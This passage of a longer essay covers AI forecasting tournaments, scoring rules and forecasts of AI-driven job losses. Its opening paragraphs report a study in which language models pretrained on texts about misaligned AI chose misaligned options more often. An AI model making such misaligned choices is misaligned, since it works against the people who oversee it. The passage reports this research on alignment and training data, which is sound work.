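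Most developers then give a model *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to correct. When they added the bad examples near the end of pretraining, some of the damage persisted.

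These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training to see how much results vary by chance. They measured which option a model picked in a short written question, not what it would do with real tools over a long task. Their post-training was simpler than that of the leading companies, and its safety examples concerned misuse by people more than AI systems seeking power. They did not test the effect of a single document such as *AI 2027*, which would make up a tiny share of the training text.

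The results count against the idea that forecasters should keep quiet to protect future models. Adding examples of AI systems behaving well reduced misaligned choices far more than removing discussion of AI did, and adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining kept most of the benefit. Adding them lowered scores on standard tests of ability by two to four percentage points. The documents that helped often described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so a developer can leave the warnings in the training data and add these examples.

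## Forecasting tournaments in which AI is both subject and contestant

Forecasting tournaments give everyone the same questions, each with rules for deciding the answer. This avoids much of the argument readers can have about which details of a scenario count. Some questions are now about AI, and AI systems enter the tournaments and sometimes win.

### How a question works

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. Each week it releases new topical questions, and the season's best forecasters share $5,000 in prizes. Metaculus also runs a tournament only for AI forecasters, which it calls *bots*. In spring 2026, it asked the bots how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file papers for a stock market listing before 15 March.

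Each question comes with criteria for resolving it and rules for ambiguous cases, and the wording can matter more than the facts. One Astral Codex Ten reader put the chance of a "yes" on a question about an AI-created song anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on what would count. For example, the judges might have to decide whether to accept a song with lyrics that an AI drafted and a person rewrote, or one with a human tune and a few AI-made loops behind it.

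After the deadline, Metaculus decides the outcome. If a question has no fair answer, Metaculus annuls it and nobody gets a score. If the event happens early, Metaculus can move the closing time back so that forecasts made after the event earn no points. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which compares forecasts of the same events by experts, Metaculus users and three AI companies, has to keep these retroactive closing dates separate from the dates when Metaculus recorded the result.

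AI systems also help judge forecasts. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster delegated much of the grading of ten of their own predictions about AI to the AI models Fable and Sol. A model could be too generous about what counts as an AI success, so close calls need a human check.

Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. To compare a bot with a person, it calculates a *head-to-head score*:

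100 × ln(bot's probability for the actual outcome ÷ person's probability for it).

Suppose the bot forecasts 60% and the person forecasts 80%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or about −29. If it doesn't happen, the bot gave 40% to the actual outcome and the person gave 20%, so the bot scores about +69. An entrant's *peer score* is the average of its scores against each of the other entrants. Entrants can't change each other's forecasts, so they still do best on average by reporting what they believe, provided they can't affect the event.

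### Bots against people

In September 2026, an AI system won the summer Metaculus Cup. It was the first AI to win the Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen had come third. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large part because a season has only about fifty questions.

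The Cup also doesn't cleanly compare people with machines, because top human forecasters already use AI for research, as De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with Preseen but still describes such placings as more like exhibition results than a strict test.

Rankings also depend on how many questions each entrant answers. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that only 54 people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was 33rd among those too. Most of the others ranked lower because they had skipped questions.

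Metaculus's comparison of bots with its own professional forecasters is stricter. In the spring, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on the questions the professionals had not answered, because choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that got lucky there. The bots couldn't copy the professionals' forecasts because they couldn't see them.

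Metaculus then combined each group's forecasts into one, taking the median for yes-or-no questions and averaging the probability distributions for numerical ones. The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score per question in each season that had a comparison, as listed in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
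| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 50%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 49.9%.

The summer gap is far too small to show which team is better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 93% of the time, though this doesn't show that they are equal. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from the bots trailing by 4.87 points to the bots leading by 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more.

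Individual professionals still have an edge over the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot and six placed in the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs another comparison, ForecastBench. Its human standard comes from *superforecasters*, Tetlock's name for the small group of people who did best in the earlier tournaments. In July 2026, FRI published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By the autumn, superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models scored just over 61.

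A perfect forecaster would score 100 on this index, and one who always says 50% would score 50. The scale fits the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. A forecaster would get that score by giving a 68.9% probability to each of a series of events that all happened.

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones now. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but Harford reports ForecastBench's own warning that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *The copier line* found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their difficulty-adjusted score hadn't changed. The index fell because the reference value that ForecastBench uses to put scores on its scale had changed.

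Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the questions in the Metaculus comparison are all short-term, so the results are weak evidence about long-range forecasting. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection matters for forecasts about AI, because the most important questions are years from resolving.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

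Tournaments are useful partly because an average of many forecasts is usually better than a typical single one, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Averaging depends on people making different mistakes, and bots can make those mistakes more alike.

Suppose each forecaster's error is typically 20 percentage points, and let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The typical error of an average of N forecasts is then

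20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

| Forecasters averaged | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 14.2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones, and adding another ninety hardly helps. Agreement among a hundred such forecasters can also make their average look more trustworthy than it is.

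Bots may make the same mistakes partly because most of their makers build on the same few leading language models, as Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* of 39 developers found. Many bots also read the same news services. In the spring tournament, eleven of Metaculus's own bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search tools. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences. Similar scores don't prove that the bots made similar mistakes, but some developers plan for shared mistakes. The best open-source bot averages several models, including Grok because its errors are less correlated with the others'.

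Small teams of bots did better than the best single bot, but large teams did worse than small ones. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. Weak bots explain part of this, since each extra member was worse than the last. Shared errors probably explain part too, because independent mistakes would have cancelled out more. Metaculus's figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

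Copying the crowd is an even more direct way to share errors. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on questions from prediction markets. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot that repeated the price would have beaten most of them without adding any information.

Copying also slows a crowd's response to news. Suppose five people say 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and ten bots copy their average of 70%. The person who said 50% learns something important and moves to 95%. The five people's average rises to 79%, but the average of all fifteen forecasts rises only to 73%. The bots will catch up as they copy the new figure, but until then the crowd forecast will understate the change.

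AI can also influence human forecasters, who may adopt its judgement along with its facts when they use it for research. Good Judgment gives an example in which market prices moved without any real signal from the Federal Reserve. Its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right, whereas an AI system tied to market prices changes its forecasts with them. If people rely on such systems, a tournament with thousands of entrants could have only a handful of independent opinions.

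### How well forecasters predicted AI

AI progress has surprised good forecasters more than most subjects have. Todd has been a member of FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since August 2025. LEAP is a recurring survey in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd's October 2026 review compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a test of difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming.

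| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

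Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so most of the panel missed by more. Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. A 5% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90.

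Company leaders did better in Todd's comparison. Developments they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists only one success among five settled public predictions, and the four misses include claims by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Ledger's editors chose this tiny sample by hand. The two assessments are also partly compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss when scored by its deadline but is still a fairly good estimate of the pace of progress.

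Forecasters underestimated what AI systems could do and how much AI companies would earn, but Todd notes that most correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

### Poor judgement or missing feedback?

Forecasters may have made these errors because they misjudged an ordinary trend or because they left out a deployment effect, such as AI speeding up the research that improves it.

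AI systems had passed Todd's end-of-2026 figures for both tests by the end of 2025. METR's study of Anthropic found that the acceleration of late 2025 was mostly due to factors other than AI's own contribution, so AI speeding up AI research probably wasn't the main reason for those early misses. It may have contributed more to the rise in the FrontierMath score from 40% to 94% over the following nine months.

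Todd's own explanation is mostly about judgement. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, a jump from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 5% and doubles every six months, it reaches 40% after 18 months, but a forecaster who expects it to gain five points every six months will predict 20%.

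Good forecasters also learn to expect little change, because most questions resolve that way. Metaculus advises its own bots that "the world changes slowly most of the time". Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that forecasters might have adapted to a long period of technological stagnation, and that expecting little change can give them good track records for years before it fails.

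If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is about a 67% chance that twenty years will pass without one. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%. Even if a catastrophe happens, their Brier scores may barely differ. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, the total is 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1.00 for the one who said 0%. A logarithmic score gives the forecaster who said 0% an infinite penalty when the catastrophe happens, which is a reason to prefer it for rare, important events.

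Some of the feedback that forecasters missed came through money rather than research. In an FRI tournament on existential risks, superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 6.4 to 11% a year. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares this with Epoch AI's range of 34 to 91%. Over six years, growth of 11% a year not quite doubles spending, while growth of 34 to 91% multiplies it by between 6 and 49. As AI systems become more useful, customers pay for them and investors put in more money, which funds larger training runs. Forecasters who treat spending as a slow background trend leave out this feedback.

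FRI could separate the two causes much as epidemiologists separate errors in a scenario from errors in a model. Panel members could forecast next year's spending and how much AI will speed up research, and then forecast a benchmark score for several values of each. Errors in the first two forecasts would suggest that they had left out the feedback. If the score they forecast for the values that actually occurred was wrong, that would suggest they had misjudged how progress responds to spending and faster research.

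### Questions that somebody can answer in advance

Most of the bots and professionals who forecast the OpenAI filing were uncertain about it, but OpenAI's lawyers would have known far more. Similarly, some employees of AI companies know a model's planned release date, and a few managers can choose it. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

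Inside knowledge is worth a lot of points. Suppose the crowd gives a 70% chance that a company will release a model by 30 June, and an entrant who knows of a delay says 1%. If the date passes without a release, that entrant beats someone who shared the crowd's view by 100 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.30), or about 119 points. That is more than six times the winning bot's average of about 19 points per question in the spring tournament.

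On a prediction market, the reward is money. If "yes" costs 70 cents, an employee who knows the answer is "no" can spend $300 on 1,000 "no" contracts at 30 cents each and collect $1,000. The purchase pushes the price towards the truth, which helps people who only want information. But the profit comes from traders who couldn't have known, and they may stop trading if this happens often.

A manager who controls the date can do more harm, because the bet gives them a reason to change it. A one-day delay, from 30 June to 1 July, would turn a losing bet into a winning one. The market price then influences the company's plans instead of forecasting them.

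Forecasters can affect some other questions just by taking part. The spring tournament's topics included Metaculus itself. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes how FRI's panel asked superforecasters when AI would beat their own benchmark score. They can't change the answers they gave in 2024, but FRI has promised to collect new ones, and people who prepare harder for the new round, or use AI to help, will change the score that AI has to beat.

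Testing AI systems on past questions gives quick results because the outcomes are already available, but the answers may be in the systems' training text. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, found no sign of this when it checked one model's search queries. But that model had learned from more recent news than its rivals, and FutureSearch couldn't rule out that this helped it choose what to search for. The training data of the models it compared ended at dates from June 2025 to May 2026.

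### Sealing forecasts and scoring them early

Hiding forecasts until a question closes prevents copying, and Metaculus already does this with its professionals. Forecasters' errors can still be correlated, because they may use the same models and read the same news. Organisers could publish how strongly entrants' errors correlate, and give more weight in the average to entrants whose errors differ from the others'.

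Sealing can also stop a forecast from influencing the event, as with the hidden answers that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed for AI oracles, but nobody can use the forecast while it is sealed. As a compromise, a tournament can collect sealed forecasts, publish their average soon afterwards, and keep the individual forecasts for scoring. The scores then reflect what forecasters believed before they saw the crowd's opinion, although the published average can still change the outcome.

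Scoring forecasts early reduces the advantage of inside knowledge. Metaculus's *spot* scores use the forecast in place at a set time. If that time is three months before a possible release, few people will know the release date, and the company may not have chosen it. The question can stay open after that for anyone who wants current information, but later forecasts aren't scored. Early forecasts are less certain, so organisers need more questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

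A ban on insiders is hard to enforce. A rule that bars a company's staff from questions about it does not cover suppliers, investors or friends, and an employee can pass a tip to someone else. The organizers of a tournament with small prizes can at least question its few winners. Policing a large market with anonymous traders is harder, and cheaters there can make more money.

Better questions can reduce the problem without anyone policing it. The question "Will any developer release a system that scores above 90% on this test by December?" depends on several companies, so one manager has less control over the answer than over a single launch. Questions about results that outsiders measure later, such as total spending on data centres, are even harder for one person to manipulate.

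### When a condition fails

Conditional questions can cover the case where governments or companies react to a forecast. A tournament might ask for the chance of a milestone by 2029 if governments restrict large training runs in 2027, and the chance if they don't. The organisers have to annul the question whose condition isn't met, and markets have to refund the bets on it.

Traders have little incentive to bet on questions with unlikely conditions, because their money is refunded if the condition isn't met. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%. A $100 stake buys 200 contracts with an expected value of $120, for an expected profit of $20. If the condition has a 20% chance of being met, the expected profit falls to $4, and the trader's money may be tied up for years. Alexander suggests that such difficulties are one reason markets have been slow to offer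 conditional questions. AI forecasters don't need a stake, and several companies already sell conditional forecasts made by AI. About a year ago, though, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead, because the condition may be a symptom rather than a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments are more likely to restrict training if progress is fast.

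| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a restriction | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone with a restriction | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone without one | 80% | 20% |

A restriction makes the milestone less likely in both columns. Suppose there are 200 possible futures, 100 of each type. Governments restrict training in 70 of them, and the milestone arrives in 37 of those (53%). In the 130 without a restriction, it arrives in 50 (38%). The correct conditional forecasts are therefore 53% with a restriction and 38% without, so a careless reader would conclude that restrictions speed AI up.

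The solution is to ask about fast and slow progress separately, which doubles the number of questions. Each further factor doubles it again, so ten factors would need 1,024 combinations. No panel of people would answer that many, but Alexander points out that an AI system could for a modest cost. Nobody has yet published a study of how well this works, and real events can't provide a full test because only one combination happens.

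FRI is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This lets them see what happens on both branches and compare an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with the real frequencies. A strategy game is far simpler than AI policy, but it can at least show whether a system that is good at one type of forecast is also good at the others.

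## Forecasts of job losses and the employers who act on them

Employers who read a forecast of job losses also decide how many people to hire. If they freeze hiring because they expect AI to do the work, they help cause the forecast losses. The best-known forecast of this kind came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in May 2025.

### What Amodei forecast

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years. He hoped the warning would jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing, so he wanted the forecast to be at least partly self-defeating.

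The forecast is hard to score because "could" gives no probability, "entry-level white-collar job" has no agreed definition, and the forecast period runs until May 2030.

Its terms also changed as people repeated it. Morris (2025), writing in Fortune the same day, kept "could" but gave only the upper limits, five years and 20%. Three days later, Harrison (2025) wrote in *The Coming White Collar Unemployment Wave* that AI "would" wipe out half the jobs, and listed the New York Times, Time and the Financial Times among the outlets that had echoed the warning.

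Amodei's view has changed too, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 he called AI a general substitute for human labour. In May he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people may do the other 10% and become ten times as productive. In June he said that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. A month later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, and that he didn't expect it to cause a noticeable one within a year.

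### Cutting jobs in advance

When Amodei gave the interview, executives were already discussing whether to leave jobs unfilled until they knew if AI could do them. Axios itself asked its managers to explain why AI couldn't do a job before it approved a new hire. Amodei's forecast can't have started this practice, though it may have encouraged it.

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. The table combines figures from HRTechCube's *Study* and HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

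| What organisations had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Made large job cuts because of AI they were actually using | 2% |
| Made or planned job cuts in anticipation of AI | 60% |
| Reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI | nearly 90% |

Davenport and Srinivasan conclude that job cuts made in anticipation of AI are thirty times as common as cuts that follow its actual use. That ratio is 60% divided by 2%, but the 2% covers only large cuts, while the 60% seems to cover cuts of any size and include planned cuts. In Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies*, 31% of companies said that using AI had already reduced their headcount. Dividing the 60% by that figure gives a ratio of about two, although the two surveys asked different companies different questions.

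Companies may also anticipate AI's effects based on their own trials rather than a public forecast, but the results of those trials don't seem to determine whether they cut jobs. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the companies that had piloted AI or similar technology, 80% had cut staff, and they had done so whether or not the technology was paying off.

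Employers are poor at forecasting even their own decisions. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, yet 39% expected a reduction in the year after that. If expecting cuts were enough to cause them, the first two figures would have been much closer. A hiring freeze may not show up in these figures if few people leave.

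### Does a forecast change hiring?

Surveys can't show whether a forecast caused job cuts, because companies that believe in AI may differ from the rest in other ways. Two experiments changed managers' beliefs at random.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers, who run firms that employ many clerks. Each adviser first guessed what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. Some then saw official estimates, which were 100% for tax clerks and 57% for auditors. The advisers had guessed too low, and those who saw the official figures raised their estimates. They also expected higher revenue and planned more training, but they didn't change their plans to hire or fire. Brüll and colleagues then matched the answers to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies these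 firms posted.

The setting may explain part of this. Clerks were scarce, and because the law largely fixes fees, a firm earns more from automation by serving more clients. The estimates also described what was technically possible and did not predict what would happen to jobs.

In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) tested a message closer to Amodei's. They showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos presenting evidence that AI displaces workers, evidence that it raises productivity, or neutral facts about AI companies. The displacement video lowered managers' staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations. About 58% of those who saw it had staffing intentions below the neutral group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the video had no effect. The productivity video had no significant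 average effect.

The same video reduced managers' willingness to adopt or promote AI even more, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A forecast of job losses could therefore cause some of the losses it predicts by discouraging hiring, and prevent others by slowing the adoption of AI. But Merritt and colleagues measured intentions just after the video, and the German study, which checked later behaviour, found no effect on it.

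Managers also consider what the work involves. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed more capacity for entry-level work. They randomly assigned each manager to read either that the work was standardised or that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read the second description were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone.

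### Investors reward the cuts

Employers also respond to their shareholders, who read forecasts too. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI agents replace office workers on a huge scale. In it, laid-off workers spend less and default on their mortgages, unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls 38%. The preface said the piece was only modelling a scenario.

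Shares fell the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The S&P 500 lost 1%, and DoorDash and American Express, both affected in the scenario, each lost more than 6.5%, according to The Edge Singapore. It also attributed the fall partly to worries about tariffs and to IBM's worst day since 2000, which came after Anthropic said that its coding tool could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

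A Bank of America economist in *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the sell-off to a bank run set off by an unfounded rumour, which was Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The comparison fits the share prices better than the jobs, because a price falls as soon as enough investors expect it to, while the unemployment in the scenario requires thousands of employers to act.

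Four days after the scenario appeared, the payments company Block announced that it would cut 40% of its staff and credited AI. Block is very unlikely to have planned such a large cut in four days, so the scenario probably didn't cause it. But Block's shares rose nearly 14% the next day. Other chief executives could see that investors would reward a large cut, and perhaps also that they should attribute the cut to AI, whether or not AI could do the work.

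### How a job forecast can defeat itself

Students can respond by choosing other careers. Suppose 100,000 graduates a year train for a field that AI has reduced to 60,000 openings, so 40% of them find no job in it. If a warning persuades 25,000 to train for something else, only 20% of the remaining graduates find no job. The warning makes a forecast of 40% unemployment less accurate, but it doesn't affect a forecast of the number of openings, which is still 60,000.

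The same reaction can make an employment forecast come true for the wrong reason. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them soon. Hospitals went on training them. If they had stopped, the number of radiologists would eventually have fallen even if the software had never been good enough to replace them. Patients would have faced a shortage, and a scorer who looked only at the number of radiologists would have judged the forecast correct.

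Scoring a forecast of job losses depends on whether governments respond by preventing the losses or only by helping the people affected. Amodei has called for wage insurance, which would support people who lose their jobs but wouldn't prevent the losses. Restrictions on AI could prevent some of them. In *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, Cameron (2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the 2026 midterm elections went against development. Fear for jobs is part of the opposition, but voters also worried about electricity and water, so job forecasts can explain only part of any slowdown.

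Companies can also reverse job cuts. In Careerminds research described by HCAMag, nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 36% had rehired for more than half. Some said the AI tools had needed more human insight than they expected. Cuts may even prevent the productivity gains meant to justify them. A business researcher writing in Fortune (2026) found that layoffs attributed to AI damage employees' attitudes to AI, which are among the strongest predictors of whether a firm becomes more productive with it.

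### Jobs by the end of 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Reaching 10% would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people. In June, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, reaching 10% would take more than 75 years. Amodei's forecast assumes that the losses will speed up sharply, so the present rate doesn't refute it, but they would have to be far larger by 2030 for the forecast to come true.

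Young workers have fared worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had hired fewer young people but had not dismissed more of them.

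The 19% is a gap between two groups of young workers, and such a gap can open without any job losses. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers, and then ten new graduates choose the less exposed occupations instead of the exposed ones. The groups now have 110 and 90 workers, a gap of 18%, and nobody is out of work. Shifts like this may explain part of the real gap, since total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. But employment in older age groups grew over the same period, so young workers still fell behind.

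Other differences between occupations may also explain part of it. In a separate comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest rates barely changed this gap, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halved it to 9 points. With all three adjustments, the gap was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the education adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI may be best at what colleges teach. They don't claim that AI caused the gap.

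Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure. Rost and Stephany cite German research that found no significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession.

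The number of layoffs that companies blame on AI is the easiest figure to find and perhaps the least informative. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that nobody refilled, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the change. It also depends on what companies choose to say. A similar count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, though AI had not become less capable. Companies may have finished a round of cuts, or found another explanation more convenient, since "market and economic conditions" had become the most commonly cited reason for the year's cuts.

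### Performance, belief or a weak economy

A company that hires 80 juniors instead of 100 might be using AI to do the work of the other 20. It might only expect AI to do that work soon. Or its sales might be falling, in which case it would have hired 80 without AI. The number of hires is the same in all three cases, but other evidence can help tell them apart.

| Reason for hiring less | When hiring falls | Output | Later hiring |
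|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | After the firm starts using AI | Holds up | Stays low |
| The firm expects AI to do the work | Possibly before it uses AI | Falls, or existing staff work harder | Recovers if AI disappoints |
| Demand is weak | At the same time in jobs AI can't do | Falls | Recovers with demand |

Job losses can also have more than one cause. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so a recession could trigger cuts that AI had made possible years earlier. Andy Challenger, of the layoff-counting firm, says companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI doesn't do those jobs.

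Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a good case that a weak economy isn't the whole explanation, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. This evidence doesn't show whether employers are responding to what AI can do or to what they believe it can do, because managers probably expect most from AI in those same jobs. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has the same weakness. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that adopters cut entry-level hiring for coding work while hiring as many experienced people as before, but it acknowledges that the adopters' expectations may have exceeded the real gains.

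A randomised trial could separate the effects of AI tools from those of employers' beliefs by varying the two independently. Researchers would recruit firms in the same industries and offer a random half of them good AI tools and training a year early. They would also show a random half of all the firms evidence that AI displaces workers, and the rest McKinsey's finding that employers had overestimated their own cuts. Both messages are true, so the trial would not deceive anyone. The researchers would then follow actual hires in payroll records for two years, long enough to see some firms rehire.

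Suppose firms of a given size hired 100 juniors the year before, and the trial gives these results.

| Hires in the following year | Told that cuts fell short | Told that AI displaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| No early tools | 80 | 74 |
| Early tools and training | 70 | 64 |

The tools reduce hiring by 10 and the change in belief reduces it by 6. Hiring fell from 100 to 80 without either. To find out how much of that fall came from the economy, the researchers could look at the same firms' hiring for jobs that AI can't do. If that hiring fell by 15%, weak demand probably explains about 15 of the 20, and the other 5 may come from AI and beliefs that the firms already had.

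If hiring at similar firms typically varies by 50 on this scale, the trial would need about 1,100 firms in each half to detect a difference of 6, using a standard rule of thumb: 16 × (50 ÷ 6)². Researchers would also need to run it in both growing and shrinking regions, since the tools might reduce hiring much more in a recession.

Using the tools may change what managers believe, so the researchers would have to ask about beliefs throughout, in the same words each time. Surveys that ask different questions can show different trends. Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* reports that the share of chief executives who expected AI to reduce hiring fell from 46% in 2024 to 20% in a later survey. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of respondents who expected smaller headcounts rose.

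The trial would still miss effects that spread between firms. A company that uses AI well may take customers from its rivals and hire more people, while the rivals hire fewer. To measure the effect on total employment, researchers would have to assign many whole towns or industries. They also could not find managers who had never heard Amodei's forecast, so the trial would measure the effect of one more message about job losses.

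## Company plans that rest on forecasts of their own AI

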